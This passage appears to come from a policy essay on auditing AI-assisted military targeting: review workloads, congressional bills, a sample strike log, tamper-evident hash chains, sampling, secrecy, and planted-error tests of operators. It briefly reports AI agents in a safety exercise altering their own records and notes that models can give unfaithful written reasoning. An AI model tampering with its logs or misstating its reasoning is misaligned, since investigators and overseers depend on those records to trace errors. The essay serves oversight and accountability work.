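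Review at every stage may be workable even at the speed of the Iran war. American doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six phases. If a review takes ten minutes (an invented figure), six reviews of each of the 340 targets struck on an average day would take 340 hours, or the work of 28 people on twelve-hour shifts. The 1,000 targets of the first day would have needed 83 people. A large command could find that many people if it considered the task important enough, though some targets would need longer reviews.

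Naming one accountable person is harder. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. In a large command, that could mean dozens of people. A single name would give the victims' families and a court somewhere to start. But if that name is always whoever clicked last, that person will become the moral crumple zone for everyone else's mistakes. The log should also identify who set the pace of work, who maintained the data and who approved the latest software update.

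In September 2026, at a hearing covered by Military Times, witnesses proposed further measures to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass laws. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wanted the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties to identify incidents in which AI played a part, which the law does not require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called for reviews after operations to determine whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths.

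Klasing's proposal would take little work and would expose missing records. If the 2025 report had needed an entry on AI for the al-Qaim strike, staff would have had to look for a record 17 months after the strike. Even from an entry of "unknown", Congress would have learned that the military could not trace its own targeting. Feldstein's proposal would take more work, because somebody has to establish what each missile hit, but it would reveal more and is the only one of these measures that would produce an error rate.

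Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask whether a system's decisions can be audited afterwards. That is a good question to ask a supplier before signing a contract. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes that suppliers provide a standard "model card" before the Pentagon buys a system, describing the system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. An investigator who knew which version was running could then look up the faults the supplier had already admitted.

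### What Congress has drafted

Section 1501 of the House version of the 2027 defence bill would create a programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary. Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, calls it the first of its kind. MeriTalk reports in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* that the programme would cover AI from development and testing through to operation. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but it is not yet law.

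The programme would suit cases like the Chinese ship, where officials discovered a chatbot's error and nobody was hurt. Without it, another command may repeat the mistake because it never heard of it. The programme would have been little help with al-Qaim. Nobody can report an AI incident without knowing that AI was involved, so incident reporting depends on logging.

People also have to be willing to report their own mistakes. American civil aviation encourages this with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, under which a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An intelligence analyst who expects to be punished for using a chatbot has a reason to keep quiet about it. Similar protection would be reasonable for near misses, but harder to justify to the families of people who have died.

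Senators have focused more on who decides. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that a provision by Mark Kelly would ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed steps of this kind but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. A rule that a human must decide does not by itself create evidence of how the human decided. At Minab, for example, the public still doesn't know what the people who approved the target saw.

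The 2026 defence act is already law, and LawAI lists its framework for assessing AI models among the notable provisions. An assessment can show how often a model fails in tests, but investigators would still need a log to learn whether it failed in a particular incident.

### One sample record

The table below is a possible record of the recommendation to strike the clinic. All the details are invented.

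| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and strike number | Record 412, strike 77 |
| Model version | 4.2, installed at 21:10 the previous evening |
| Inputs and their dates | Database entry, last verified 38 months ago; intercepted radio signal, 40 months ago |
| Output and confidence | "Militia radio station", 91%, strike recommended |
| What the screen showed | Map, label and score; no warning about the age of the entry (image of the screen saved) |
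| Orders in force | Open the latest satellite image for every target; approve 60 targets by 10:00 |
| Time spent and files opened | 20 seconds; satellite image not opened |
| Approver | The operator, with the commander who set the deadline also named |
| Changes made | None to the target, coordinates or weapon |
| Outcome | Added at 16:30: missile hit the coordinates; eleven people reported dead; building was a clinic |

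An investigator could use this record to find most of the failures in an afternoon. The inputs were more than three years old, the software was less than a day old, the usual warning was missing, and the operator did not open the image. The entry on orders would also point to the commander's deadline.

An investigator should ask what the model's 91% confidence score referred to. It may have been the estimated probability that the radio signal came from this building 40 months ago, which would be consistent with a clinic being there now.

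Software should fill in as many of the log's fields as possible, since an operator with 60 targets to approve will not write careful notes. This software should be separate from the model, because an AI system with access to its own records might change them, as the OpenAI agents did in the safety exercise. Staff should add the outcome as a new, linked entry and leave the original unchanged.

### How linked hashes reveal tampering

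After a disaster, somebody may try to change a logged "20 seconds" to "120 seconds". Linked hashes make such changes detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one. In a linked log, the software includes the previous entry's fingerprint when it calculates the next one, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

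In a toy version, each entry contains only the number of seconds an operator spent. Its fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the seconds and dividing by 97. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Seconds recorded | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes entry 1 to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
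| 2 | 140 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 95 | 16 | 43 |

Suppose an inspector outside the command received the last fingerprint, 16, at the end of the shift. When the inspector later recalculates the chain from the altered log, the result is 43 instead of 16, which shows that the log has changed. With all three fingerprints, the inspector would also see that the mismatch begins at entry 1.

The toy function is easy to defeat. Changing 20 seconds to 117 doesn't alter any fingerprint, because 117 also leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 97. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint as a given one.

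The inspector's copy is essential because a command that holds the entire log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving a chain that looks intact. The command therefore has to send the inspector the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour, since any alteration made before it is sent will go undetected.

Hashes also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a colleague was using the operator's account, the log will preserve the wrong name.

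### What the fields would have answered

| Case and open question | Field that would help | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaim: did Maven propose this target? | Model version and output, filed under the strike number | Whether the analysts would have found the target without Maven |
| Al-Qaim: did the missile hit what the analysts intended? | Approved coordinates and outcome | Why nobody noticed al-Rawi |
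| Chinese ship: was the chatbot commercial or governmental? | Model version | Why the analyst chose it |
| Chinese ship: did the analyst have the manifest and read it? | Inputs and files opened | Whether the analyst understood it |
| Minab: did Maven warn anyone that the data was old? | What the screen showed, and to whom | Why someone ignored a warning, if there was one |
| Minab: which images did the planners use, and who checked them? | Inputs, their dates and files opened | Why the analyst's 2019 note never reached the database |

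The strike number might have mattered most at al-Qaim, where Central Command could not connect Maven's use that night to one missile.

The last row shows that logging the targeting software isn't enough. The error at Minab began in a database years before anyone opened Maven. Investigators would also need that database's history of changes, including proposed corrections that nobody entered.

### Too much data, or too secret

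These records would take up little storage. If each one is a megabyte, including an image of the screen, records of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days would need 13 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Adding ten times as many rejected recommendations would bring the total to only 143 gigabytes. Video takes far more space, but a record can contain the video's location and digital fingerprint instead of a copy.

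Reading the records is harder, because 13,000 of them at half an hour each would take 6,500 hours. Reviewers could examine every case in which somebody reports civilian harm, plus a random 2% of the rest. The random sample would be about 260 records and take 130 hours. If 1% of all the records contained a serious mistake, reviewers would find two or three in the sample on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 7% (0.99^260). A sample of this size is enough to discover a common problem, but reviewers would probably miss a fault that affects one target in 10,000.

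Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a targeting log could reveal sources, sensors and the model's weaknesses. But investigators with security clearances can read the log without publishing it, and the public needs much less. The Pentagon could disclose whether AI proposed a target, how old the data was and whether staff followed the review rules without describing any sensors. Even the age of the data might sometimes reveal too much, for example by showing when an informant last visited a site. An inspector could then approve the omission, so that the command would not decide alone what to withhold.

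A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the record it was made from, so an organisation without access to secrets could keep the fingerprints. Very short records are an exception. If a record contains only "approved" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

### Lost connections and opaque models

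A battery or drone that loses contact with headquarters can store its log locally and send the fingerprints when the connection returns. The log may be lost if the enemy destroys the equipment before then, so the equipment should send the most useful fields first whenever it has even a weak connection. Numbering the entries would at least show how many are missing.

Broken recorders, like those of the Patriot battalion in 2003, may be a greater obstacle to keeping records than enemy action, and a rule requiring logs does not fix them. Commanders are unlikely to withdraw a battery from combat because its recorder has failed, but they could be required to report the failure within a day and add a second person to each decision until the recorder is repaired.

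Chapa warned that some AI systems may be hard to audit afterwards, because it may be unclear why a complex model produced its output. ARI contrasts modern AI with older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, whose fixed rules engineers can trace. The contrast is fair, but even with traceable rules, the Patriot investigators lacked the data to establish the exact causes, which suggests that data matters at least as much as an explanation of the model.

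If investigators have the same model version, inputs and settings, they can also run the model again. In the clinic case, they could replace the old database entry with a current one and see whether the recommendation disappeared. If it did, the old entry would be the likely cause, even if nobody could explain the model's internal calculations. If the model's output varies between runs, they would have to run it many times with each entry and compare how often it recommended the strike.

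The written reasoning that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to preserve is less reliable evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer. They suggest that the Pentagon address this by buying only systems whose written reasoning is faithful, but suppliers cannot yet guarantee this. Investigators should treat the model's explanation as a claim to check against the inputs.

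### Who keeps the log

The armed forces usually hold the evidence about their own mistakes. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers, not from governments. Keeping better logs does not change this if the command under investigation can withhold them.

The usual remedy is to give someone else a copy. The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances and some legal independence, but the president can dismiss the holder of the post, as President Trump did in January 2025. It would be safer for the inspector general to hold an encrypted copy of the log and for GAO, which works for Congress, to hold the fingerprints. Anyone who wanted to alter the record unnoticed would then need help from both.

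Keeping a log also costs money. According to Military Times, the inspector general found in May that the Pentagon had stopped funding its platform for data on civilian harm, that specialists had left or moved to other jobs, and that a senior committee overseeing the work no longer met. This happened even though federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians. Congress would have to fund a log separately and ask for regular proof that it was working.

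Deadlines should run from the incident, not from the end of the inquiry as the House has proposed for Minab. Under the civil aviation rule, which counts from the accident, a preliminary statement on the strike would have been due on 30 March. By then, investigators had traced the coordinates to outdated data, which the Pentagon could have reported. A fixed deadline may produce a thin first report, and officers may fear that early findings will prejudice a trial. The first report could leave out names and list the questions that remain open.

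### Approvals without real review

A log can be complete and accurate even if the thousands of approvals it records are worthless. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. This would prevent instant approval but little else. Opening the clinic's image took two minutes, and the Israeli officer known as B. achieved little by spending 20 seconds on each name. An operator can also wait out any minimum without examining anything.

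The time spent and the files opened are better evidence together than separately, but operators who know what the log records can open every file and read none. Planting errors is a more reliable check. Airport security services test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A targeting unit could mix 20 old cases with known mistakes into a month's work. A careful operator might catch 16 of them and one who only glances at the files might catch two, even if the log shows that both spent the same time and opened the same files.

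Planting false targets in a live system is dangerous, because the system might pass one to a weapon. The software would have to withdraw each planted case as soon as the operator approved it, and that safeguard could fail. Commanders could avoid the risk by replaying old cases on a separate system, although operators who know they are being tested may take more care than usual.

If everyone in a unit misses the planted errors, the likely cause is the workload or the orders, and retraining individuals won't help much. The results should therefore go both to the operators' supervisors and to someone who can reduce the number of targets.
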